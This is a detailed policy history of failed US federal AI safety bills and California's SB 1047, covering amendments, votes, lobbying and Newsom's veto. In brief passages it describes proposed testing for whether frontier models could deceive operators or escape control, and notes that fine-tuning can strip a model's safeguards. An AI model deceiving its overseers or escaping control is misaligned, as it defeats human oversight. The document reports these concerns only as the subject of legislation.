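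Cruz objected at the committee's markup on 31 July. According to MeriTalk, he said the bill would write into law a "radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by White House political staff and people from the big technology companies. NIST's guidance listed misinformation, environmental damage and the amplification of social biases among the risks of generative AI, which he took as a sign of the institute's politics. He also argued that federal agencies could use the bill to make secret international agreements and indirectly bring European-style regulation into the United States.

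Cantwell replied that such agreements were not binding and that Biden's order was not in any of the bills before the committee. She was right that the bill left out the order's reporting rules, but it would have made permanent an institution the order had created, so Cruz's complaint had some basis.

At the markup, the committee rejected Cruz's amendment to rescind Biden's order by 14 to 12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). The bill's Republican sponsors therefore voted to rescind the order, and evidently saw no contradiction in keeping the institute. Axios describes an amendment by Cruz that would have replaced the bill with a ten-year ban on Biden's order or anything similar, and reports that no other senator supported it. If these were separate amendments, other Republicans agreed with Cruz about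 rescinding the order but not about dropping the institute.

Cruz also won some changes. One would require the White House to tell agencies that their AI policies should not include guidance describing one race or sex as inherently superior, or the country as fundamentally racist. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* lists another, which would restrict the work of outside fellows and require annual audits of them. The committee then approved the amended bill by voice vote, in which members call out their votes without a count.

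A similar bill in the House would have set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" with $10 million for its first year. The center's mission included safety, although its name left the word out. The bill was also more favorable to companies, because it would have barred federal and state governments from regulating a company using information that the company had given NIST.

### December 2024

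A bill approved in committee could still fail to get a vote in the full Senate. The Senate passes most minor bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. A senator can warn party leaders of an objection in advance, which is called a hold. The majority leader can still bring up the bill, but ending debate requires 60 of the 100 votes and can take days of Senate time. Democrats and allied independents held 51 seats, so even with all their votes and those of the bill's four Republican sponsors, Schumer would have needed five more Republicans.

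Sponsors of small bills therefore try to attach them to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to enact regardless. The annual defence policy bill was the obvious choice. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that Republicans were the most hopeful that this would work in the weeks after the November election. But defence bill negotiators are reluctant to include an addition that senior members of the responsible committee oppose, and Cruz was the senior Republican on that committee.

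The attempt to finish AI legislation before the end of 2024 failed. Schumer told the Senate on 10 December that he and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had agreed that committees should try to meet that deadline (Congressional Record, 2024). He said Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" after the election, but later in the speech blamed a "handful" of them. Axios reported that a few Republican "hold-outs", including Cruz, had kept the AI bills out of must-pass legislation, which does not necessarily mean that anyone placed a formal hold. Young complained that nobody had ever made a substantive objection to his bill.

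Cantwell formally reported the bill to the Senate on 18 December, more than four months after the markup. FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists its last action as placement on the Senate's calendar of bills ready for debate. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended sixteen days later.

Slow committee work contributed to the bill's failure. The Commerce Committee rescheduled its markup several times and did not vote until three months before the election. The bill then depended on the short session after the election, when Congress had little time and Republicans were about to take control of the Senate and the White House. The delay made the bill more likely to fail but did not make failure certain, since the committee did approve it.

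Cruz's motive is fairly clear. In July he linked the institute to Biden's order, and in December Axios reported that he still saw the AI bills as an extension of the Democrats' regulatory approach. He held that view even though Republican colleagues sponsored the bill and the committee had accepted some of his amendments.

The election's added effect is harder to judge. Schumer described it as the turning point, but he was also blaming his opponents. A Republican who disliked the bill had good reason to wait for a Republican Senate, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, predicted in November that Congress might "hit pause" for that reason. But the procedure had also changed. In July Cruz needed a majority of the committee and did not have one, while in December he needed only to withhold his agreement, so he might have stopped the bill even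 if the Democrats had won. Schumer also chose how to use his floor time, and in the same speech he announced that the Senate would spend the week on nominations.

Company lobbying is the least plausible cause. Technology companies and their associations had publicly asked for this bill, and Cruz had attacked it partly for being too close to them. The companies may not have pushed very hard for it in December, since voluntary standards mattered less to them than other business before Congress, but that would not amount to opposing it.

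### After the repeal of the order

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting rules for developers. The AI Safety Institute survived, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53 in California, by introducing the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require the Energy Department to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, in classified conditions where necessary. The department would look for signs that a model could escape control, deceive its operators, help to make weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.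 A developer that did not take part would be barred from releasing its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

The bill required a developer to submit its model for testing and supply what the department asked for, but the model did not have to pass. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as a system of approvals, but a company could have released its model even after a damning report. The Romney group's bill would have allowed an official to prevent that. The 2023 plan had called for licences. Under this bill, the Energy Secretary would instead have recommended a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, possibly including licences. The bill also asked for options such as nationalisation, in case anyone seemed likely to build AI that surpassed people at most tasks and could escape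 their control.

In comments quoted by Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford University argued that testing AI before release was important but not enough, because some failures appear only in use. He wanted a system for reporting such failures. The senators had included one in their 2023 framework but left it out of the bill.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. In June 2026, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed that referral as the latest action. The committee held no markup, so there were no recorded votes or objections, and the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances. A chair can stop a bill by leaving it off the agenda, and Cruz's priority was a federal law that would override state AI rules. The White House was warning that heavy regulation would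 slow innovation and help China. The 2024 election had given opponents of such rules control of both the committee and the presidency, so it mattered more directly to this bill than to the Future of AI Innovation Act. Companies had an obvious interest in keeping their weights and training data to themselves, but there is no clear sign that lobbying stopped the bill.

Young said in December 2024 that he would reintroduce the Future of AI Innovation Act and was "happy to call it something else". He and Cantwell brought it back in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. The new version would authorise the renamed center to develop voluntary standards and guidelines with industry, and it kept the testing programmes, research prizes and international coalition. By then the institute had largely lost its connection to Biden, but Cruz had gone from being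 a minority member of the committee to chairing it.

The Trump administration itself came to support voluntary testing in 2026. Roll Call reported that Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, days before House members published a draft bill combining federal AI rules with limits on state ones. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks became a national security concern. This suggests that Republican resistance to government testing depended partly on whose programme it was and partly on how dangerous the models seemed.

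## California's SB 1047 in the legislature: the bill, its opponents and its amendments

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, three months before Schumer's group published its roadmap in Washington. The March version would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards and created a state body to oversee them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Legislators amended the bill ten times before passing it on 29 August. The amendments removed the oversight body and some of the penalties but kept the central rule, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

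### The duties in the final text

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature sent to the governor covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Some summaries give only one of these thresholds. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, mentions only the cost, while others mention only the number of operations. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but it could not lower the cost thresholds.

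Before training the model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers. It also had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it, and publish a copy that left out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the work. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The ban therefore covered internal use of a dangerous model, which *Certified Safe* had identified as a weak point of licensing.

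Developers also had to be able to shut down training, the model and any modified copies under their control. In addition to the annual audits and 72-hour incident reports, a senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General. Operators of large data centres had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to cut them off.

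The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. The developer of a model that cost just over $100 million to train could therefore have faced penalties of up to about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, or order the developer to stop the conduct at issue.

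A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation, from the open-source community, the AI industry and three fields of safety and security. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which might have made the industry seat hard to fill.

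### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, sponsored the bill, which in California means that they proposed it and campaigned for it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the bill's supporters as of June, including the state's service workers' union, AI safety research groups and several small AI companies. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, backed it. Hinton, who had worked at Google, wanted "legislation with real teeth". Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, announced his support two days before the Assembly vote. In September, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it.

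The same committee document lists 19 organisations that opposed the bill outright, led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and the technology associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Some, such as the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, had no obvious stake in frontier models. No leading AI developer is listed under its own name, although technology companies belonged to several of the associations.

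Google and Meta each wrote to Wiener with their objections. OpenAI followed on 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote, with a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The year before, OpenAI's chief executive had publicly supported licensing, which would have imposed heavier duties than the bill.

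Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter against the bill for founders to sign, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned publicly against it. Some academics also opposed the bill, notably Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who argued that it would hurt university research and openly released models. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up, but university researchers who could not afford to train large models had reason to worry about losing access to open ones.

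Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, said they would support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic took the same position in July and became the only leading developer to negotiate publicly over the text.

### Claims that misread the bill

Until August, the bill required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. This was the basis for the most alarming claim in the investors' campaign, that developers could go to prison if they failed to foresee how someone would misuse their model. But perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong would not have qualified.

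Another claim was that every open model would need a built-in "kill switch". The June text was partly open to this reading. Its definition of a shutdown covered modified copies only if the developer controlled them, but it listed the original model simply as "a covered model", without that limit. The committee insisted that the bill applied to models under the developer's own control, and the final version made this explicit.

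CalChamber made a better point about the version that reached the committee, which let a developer escape most duties by showing that its model had no hazardous capabilities. The developer had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test, and CalChamber called this a "catch-22". According to a hearing transcript from CalMatters, the committee agreed that the provision was confusing and removed it in June with Wiener's consent. Every developer of a covered model now had to meet the duties, which was not the solution CalChamber wanted.

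Opponents also described the bill as a burden on start-ups. The committee replied that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the compute needed to be covered. Under those thresholds, an ordinary start-up would not have had to write safety protocols. But start-ups that build on a large developer's models could still have lost access to them if the developer stopped giving them away for fear of liability.

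### The stronger objections

The sponsors' hardest problem was a developer's responsibility for what other people did to its model. CalChamber argued that liability should fall on the person who intended the harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every use. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards.

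The committee's figures supported part of this objection. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the compute needed to train a covered model. But OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes.

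The sponsors replied that the bill did not demand a guarantee. In the final version, a developer had to take reasonable care and was liable only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the original developer would not be responsible if, for example, a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This answer is sound on liability, but it might not have reassured a company deciding whether to release its model's weights, because the company could not be sure in advance what a court would accept as reasonable care.

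The final text may also have contained a gap. Read literally, its definition of a modified copy included fine-tuning only when it cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap changes that most worried the committee. The developer's tests still had to account for later modifications, so the omission may have been a drafting error.

CalChamber also argued that the state should regulate high-risk applications instead of the technology, as Microsoft and Mistral had argued in Brussels. For a hiring tool, the company that uses the software is the obvious one to regulate. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a person who misuses a model to make one will not follow rules on its use, and the developer may be the only party that can take precautions.

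Finally, opponents wanted Congress to act instead of California. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for a national approach and noted that many of its coalition's members had signed the White House commitments. In another hearing transcript from CalMatters, Wiener replied that he would welcome a federal law, but that Congress had failed to act on social media and data privacy despite years of bipartisan support. He added that a president could revoke an executive order "in a heartbeat", which Trump did the following January. The bill would not have applied where federal law overrode it. Differing state laws do burden companies, but in August 2024 no congressional committee was close to producing the law that opponents were asking California to wait for.

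### The amendments of August 2024

The Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill on 15 August with many changes. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described the changes as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to the industry. The main comparison is between the text the Assembly privacy committee proposed in June and the text both houses passed.

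| Measure | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | New models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; fine-tuned models at or above 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, but fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million |
| Duties | Provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk; name specific tests before training | Take "reasonable care"; record specific tests before release; publish the protocol |
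| Outside checking | New Frontier Model Division; no release from 2028 without an accredited auditor's certificate | No division; yearly audits from 2026, with published reports and binding rules for auditors |
| Penalties | Up to 10 or 30 per cent of development cost excluding labour; perjury for false certification | Up to 10 or 30 per cent of training compute cost, and only after harm or an imminent threat; no perjury clause |
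| Start date | Audits in 2028 | Audits and the main penalties in 2026 |

The amendments hardly changed the bill's coverage of the companies that trained the largest models. The new cost threshold for fine-tuning helped smaller firms that adapted other companies' models, and no agency could lower that threshold.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was modest. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, where conduct is compared with what a sensible developer would have done in the same position. Under "reasonable assurance", a developer might have had to show that its model was safe enough, whereas "reasonable care" put more weight on the developer's conduct. Under the final text, courts were to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols.

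Removing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill more. Under the June version, the division would have accredited auditors, reviewed developers' certificates, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and charged fees to fund its work. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead", and that the division's three most important jobs went to the existing Government Operations Agency. The amendments also kept the board and expanded it from five members to nine. But no office would have had the routine task of reading what developers submitted, and the Attorney General has many other laws to enforce.

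Narrowing the penalties weakened the bill most. The June text let the Attorney General seek some remedies, such as an order to delete a model, only if there was harm or an imminent threat, but it apparently set no such condition on civil penalties. The August amendments extended the condition to civil penalties. A developer that skipped its audit or published a worthless protocol would therefore have paid no civil penalty unless harm or an imminent threat followed.

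Under the amended bill, the state could still act before a catastrophe. A single injury or damage to property could trigger a penalty, even if the harm fell far below the bill's definition of a critical harm. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred, although Calvin notes that California courts grant one only against a threat of irreparable injury. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) accurately reported the new limit on penalties, but a reader could easily mistake this for a limit on all enforcement.

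A few amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with limited redactions, instead of sending them to the division. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented the facts could face a penalty. The exception for publicly available information became narrower, so a model that assembled obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon would no longer be exempt just because each paper was public. Annual audits would start two years earlier, but a developer would no longer need a certificate before releasing a model.

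### How much Anthropic obtained

In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) reported for TechCrunch that legislators had taken advice from Anthropic. Wiener told Zeff he believed the amendments had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Anthropic's letter of 23 July had asked him to limit enforcement before harm occurred and to drop the Frontier Model Division, and he did both within four weeks.

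The evidence for Anthropic's influence is strongest on the removal of the division. In June the Assembly privacy committee was still giving the division more powers, including accrediting auditors and controlling the compute thresholds, so removing it in August reversed the bill's direction. The evidence on enforcement is more mixed. Anthropic probably influenced the result, but according to the June analysis, Wiener had promised to restructure the penalties with the Assembly's judiciary committee more than a month before Anthropic wrote.

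Other changes had different origins. Wiener had also agreed in June to work on the board's structure and to move CalCompute, the planned public computing centre, to the University of California. The final text dropped a requirement for developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, which Calvin attributes to comments from start-ups and larger companies. Calvin does not say in his overview where the "reasonable care" standard came from. CalChamber had attacked "reasonable assurance" before Anthropic's letter, though mainly in connection with the exemption that the committee had already removed.

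Anthropic then became more supportive of the bill but did not formally endorse it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", as quoted by TechYes. CalChamber remained opposed, and in an alert on 23 August, a week after the amendments, it called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said that clarification could not repair it. OpenAI also wrote a letter after the amendments, in which it mainly argued for federal regulation. Wiener could satisfy a company that objected to particular clauses, but no amendment would have satisfied opponents who objected to a state law.

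### Votes in both houses

The bill never lost a vote. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the Senate's first vote, on 21 May, as 32 to 1. Opposition then grew as the bill moved through the Assembly's committees, which passed it 8 to 0 in privacy, 9 to 1 in judiciary and 11 to 3 in appropriations.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 in its final vote on 28 August, according to the official count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). CalChamber's vote record (2024) has the same figures. Seven Democrats and nine Republicans voted no, two Republicans voted yes, and 15 members did not vote. Wiener's office announced the result as 49 to 15. Fortune (2024) reported 41 to 9, which was probably an early tally, since 41 is the bare majority needed in the 80-seat house.

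The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Although the bill had become weaker since May, opponents had gained eight votes and supporters had lost two, so much of the change must have come from senators who had not voted the first time. The campaign against the bill may have persuaded them to take a side, but it did not threaten the majority.

### Polls and lobbying money

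After the Assembly vote, Calvin claimed that the "vast majority" of Californians supported the bill. Poll results varied widely depending on who commissioned them. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told respondents that SB 1047 would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Given that description in late August, 70 per cent supported the bill and 13 per cent opposed it.

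CalChamber's poll found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. CalChamber told respondents that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI, that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that jobs and investment could be lost. That wording was seriously misleading, because the developer duties applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million training a new model or $10 million fine-tuning a covered one. The institute's question was closer to the bill's text but omitted any possible costs. The polls are good evidence that people like the idea of safety tests, but not that they had a settled opinion of SB 1047.

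Lobbying figures are also hard to interpret, because California requires organisations to list the bills they lobby on and report their total spending, but not how much they spent on each bill. Google's spending on lobbying in California reached a record in the third quarter of 2024, which included the August amendments to SB 1047 and the final votes, but an unknown share of it went on fighting another bill, which would have made Google pay news publishers for their work. CalChamber's spending is hard to attribute for the same reason, since it opposed many other bills that year, including one on automated decisions and another that would have charged polluters for climate damage.

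## Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

After the Legislature's votes in late August, Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to decide on SB 1047. A California bill becomes law if the governor signs it or takes no action by the deadline. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The *Senate Supplemental File* (California State Senate, 2024) lists vetoed bills awaiting an override vote, but the Legislature very rarely overrides a governor. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with 30 votes, enough for an override, and the Assembly with 48, six short of the number required. To override a veto, Democratic leaders would have had to find six more votes and defy a governor of their own party whose signature they needed on other bills.

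Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September. The Legislature had finished its two-year session a month earlier, so Wiener could not amend the text to meet the governor's objections and would have to introduce a new bill. In KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener complained that Newsom's office had not engaged with Wiener's office while the bill was moving through the Legislature. Newsom generally did not comment on pending bills, according to Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats urge veto of California AI bill*. But a governor's staff can negotiate in private, and by Wiener's account Newsom's staff did not try.

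### The reasons in the veto message

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) first objected to using a model's size to decide whether the law applied. He contrasted a threshold based on cost and computation with an evaluation of a system's "actual risks". The bill used both. Its thresholds determined which models had to be assessed, much as Heim and Koessler had recommended, and the assessment determined whether the developer could release them. Newsom's contrast was a fairer criticism of the bill's fixed costs, since the developer of a large but harmless model would still have had to write a safety protocol and pay for yearly audits.

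His second objection was that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law covering only large models could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill did have this gap. It would not have covered a biology model that cost $5 million to train, and no agency could have lowered the cost threshold to include one. But the gap is a strange reason for a veto, because the veto left large models uncovered too. Newsom might have feared that a partial law would reduce the pressure for a better one, but he did not make that argument.

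Almost none of the bill's opponents had asked for wider coverage. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post that relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, Scott Alexander slightly overstated this by doubting that anyone in the world held Newsom's view. Three weeks before the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the size test was "too narrow" because cheaper models could still cause critical harms. But CalChamber offered this as an example of poor drafting and did not propose a law for cheaper models. Two members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), came closer to asking for wider coverage. They worried that a law covering only a few big companies would let those companies capture the regulator, and they wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to comply with the same requirements.

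A stronger argument against this objection is that Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. That law also identifies frontier models by their training compute and places its main duties on the largest developers, so it does not cover cheap, specialised models either.

Newsom's third objection was that the bill did not account for how people used a system, such as in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The bill's duties did not vary with use, but they fell on the model's developer, so a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties. Regulating by use would also do little against deliberate misuse, as Alexander pointed out.

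Newsom's last objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the term, but he presumably meant a study of how quickly models' abilities and dangers were growing. The Legislature had no such study, and the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations matched the one in Biden's executive order rather than any measured point at which models became dangerous. Newsom thought the bill adapted too little to new evidence, although it required developers to test their own models and let the state agency revise the compute threshold. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups had attacked that power to revise as a source of uncertainty, fearing that officials would use it too freely.

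This objection was stronger than the other three. A ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" works only if someone can measure the risk, and the available tests were poor. SIIA (2024), another trade association, told Newsom that the standards the bill assumed did not exist. Supporters could answer that "reasonable care" did not demand certainty, and that mature tests may arrive after the first dangerous model. The two sides disagreed about how much to require while the science was uncertain, and Newsom did not say in his message how much evidence would be enough.

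Elsewhere in his veto message, Newsom agreed with much of the case for the bill. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, that penalties must be enforceable and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, observed that safety protocols were SB 1047's main requirement. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

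### Appeals from Congress

The most unusual appeal came from eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organised a letter to Newsom on 15 August with Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. She sat beside Newsom at the Democratic National Convention a few days later. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), the members wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill concentrated on extreme scenarios while neglecting misinformation and deepfakes. They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control what other people did with their products.

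In a letter dated 19 August, the same day as the amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division, Lofgren and Eshoo told the Speaker of the Assembly, with a copy to Newsom, that the amended bill was better but still unacceptable. They argued that the country should prevent biological and chemical attacks by controlling the physical materials and equipment needed for the weapons. They also said a Californian restriction on open models would achieve little, because a developer could publish the same model in another state and Californians could download it. Any state law has this limit, though it matters less if the companies that train the largest models all do business in California. Lofgren and Eshoo also feared for America's lead over China, and wanted the state to defer to Congress.

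Newsom's veto message repeated some of Lofgren's language. He wrote that the US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren had used the same eight words in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. A match that long is unlikely to be a coincidence, so Newsom's staff had probably read her letters closely or worked from material that she had also used. Newsom's last objection also resembles her broader argument that rules needed an evidentiary basis that did not yet exist. The overlap is good evidence that her case influenced how he explained the veto, but weaker evidence that she changed his decision, because staff who had already decided on a veto would also have looked for arguments to support it.

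Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported that she repeated her objections as it went to the governor. Pelosi represented San Francisco and was close to Newsom. POLITICO's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), by Jeremy White and Lara Korte, reports that many people saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who wanted her seat in Congress and might have to compete for it with her daughter. Another possible motive was that her district had many AI companies. Neither POLITICO nor KQED quotes anyone with direct knowledge of her reasons.

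### Letters from business and researchers

Fourteen organisations signed CalChamber's letter of 6 September. They warned that the bill would drive investment out of the state and reminded Newsom of his remark, at a Berkeley event that spring, that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it over-regulated AI. As an alternative, they said they would support an executive order or a bill the following year that built on federal safety standards.

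Some groups signed more than one letter, so the number of letters overstates the number of independent opponents. The NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital firms, signed CalChamber's letter and then sent its own six days later, with the same warning about "other tech hubs both inside and outside the U.S." The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both CalChamber's letter and NetChoice's.

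An *Open Letter* asking for a veto listed 228 signatures, a few of them duplicates. Many came from founders and investors, including partners at Andreessen Horowitz, and others came from respected researchers such as Ion Stoica of Berkeley and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. Ganguli urged Newsom to regulate uses of AI and not to make people afraid to release open models. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, signed as a professor at New York University, although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and generally favours AI regulation, also complained to Roll Call about the bill's effect on open models.

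Newsom also heard from the bill's supporters. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, an appeal by the bill's supporters, more than 4,000 people phoned the governor's office in September to ask him to sign, and more than 7,000 signed a petition. Scientists of similar standing to the letter's signatories opposed the bill, so Newsom could have found eminent support for either decision.

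### What is known about the donors

Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and Democratic donor, appears in most accounts of private pressure on Newsom. POLITICO names him among the wealthy investors who fought the bill. In *SB 1047 our side of the story*, Alexander writes that Conway gave $200,000 in 2021 to the campaign against recalling Newsom, and that he "apparently" lobbied against the bill. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, says Conway "reportedly lobbied hard" and seemingly even threatened Wiener's career.

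None of these accounts identifies a meeting or message in which Conway asked Newsom for a veto, or names a witness to such a request. Conway's interests were also mixed. POLITICO notes that he had supported Wiener as well as Newsom, and Transformer lists OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic among his investments. Anthropic had come to favour the bill on balance.

Other investors had access or influence too. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of the governor. POLITICO reports more generally that the bill's opponents employed lobbying firms whose principals had ties to Newsom. Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, praised the veto, but this isn't evidence that they influenced it, since people who had never spoken to Newsom also praised it.

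In a public interview earlier in September, Newsom told Marc Benioff, a close friend and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness." He added that signing the wrong bills over several years could do serious damage. He was describing his own concern, and there is no sign that Benioff had asked him to veto SB 1047.

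The table lists the main claims with a grade for the evidence behind each. A claim is documented if a public letter, statement or recorded remark supports it, reported if a writer asserts it without naming a source, and inferred if someone deduced it from interests, friendships or timing.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eight House members and several business coalitions asked for a veto | Documented | Signed letters |
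| Pelosi opposed the bill | Documented | Public statement |
| Newsom feared losing California's lead in AI | Documented | Interview with Benioff |
| Conway lobbied against the bill | Reported | POLITICO, Astral Codex Ten and Transformer, without named sources |
| Andreessen Horowitz hired a confidant of Newsom | Reported | Transformer |
| Donors changed Newsom's decision | Inferred | Past donations and praise after the veto |
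| Pelosi acted to weaken Wiener | Inferred | Rivalry over her seat |
| Newsom was protecting a run for president | Inferred | Opinions of political observers |

### The expert group and its report

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop "responsible guardrails". The group would focus on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Its best-known member was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and start-up founder who had opposed SB 1047. She led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

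Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told POLITICO that it was "ironic" to give this work to outspoken opponents of the bill, and doubted that anything meaningful would come of it. Li replied that it would be just as ironic to design safeguards without the people building AI. She added that if a stake in a start-up was a conflict of interest, so was the much larger role big technology companies already had in policy.

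The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the group's draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reviewed existing research and the history of regulation in other fields, including tobacco and energy. It included no new model tests, so it was broader and less quantitative than the phrase "trajectory analysis" had suggested. It took no position on any particular bill.

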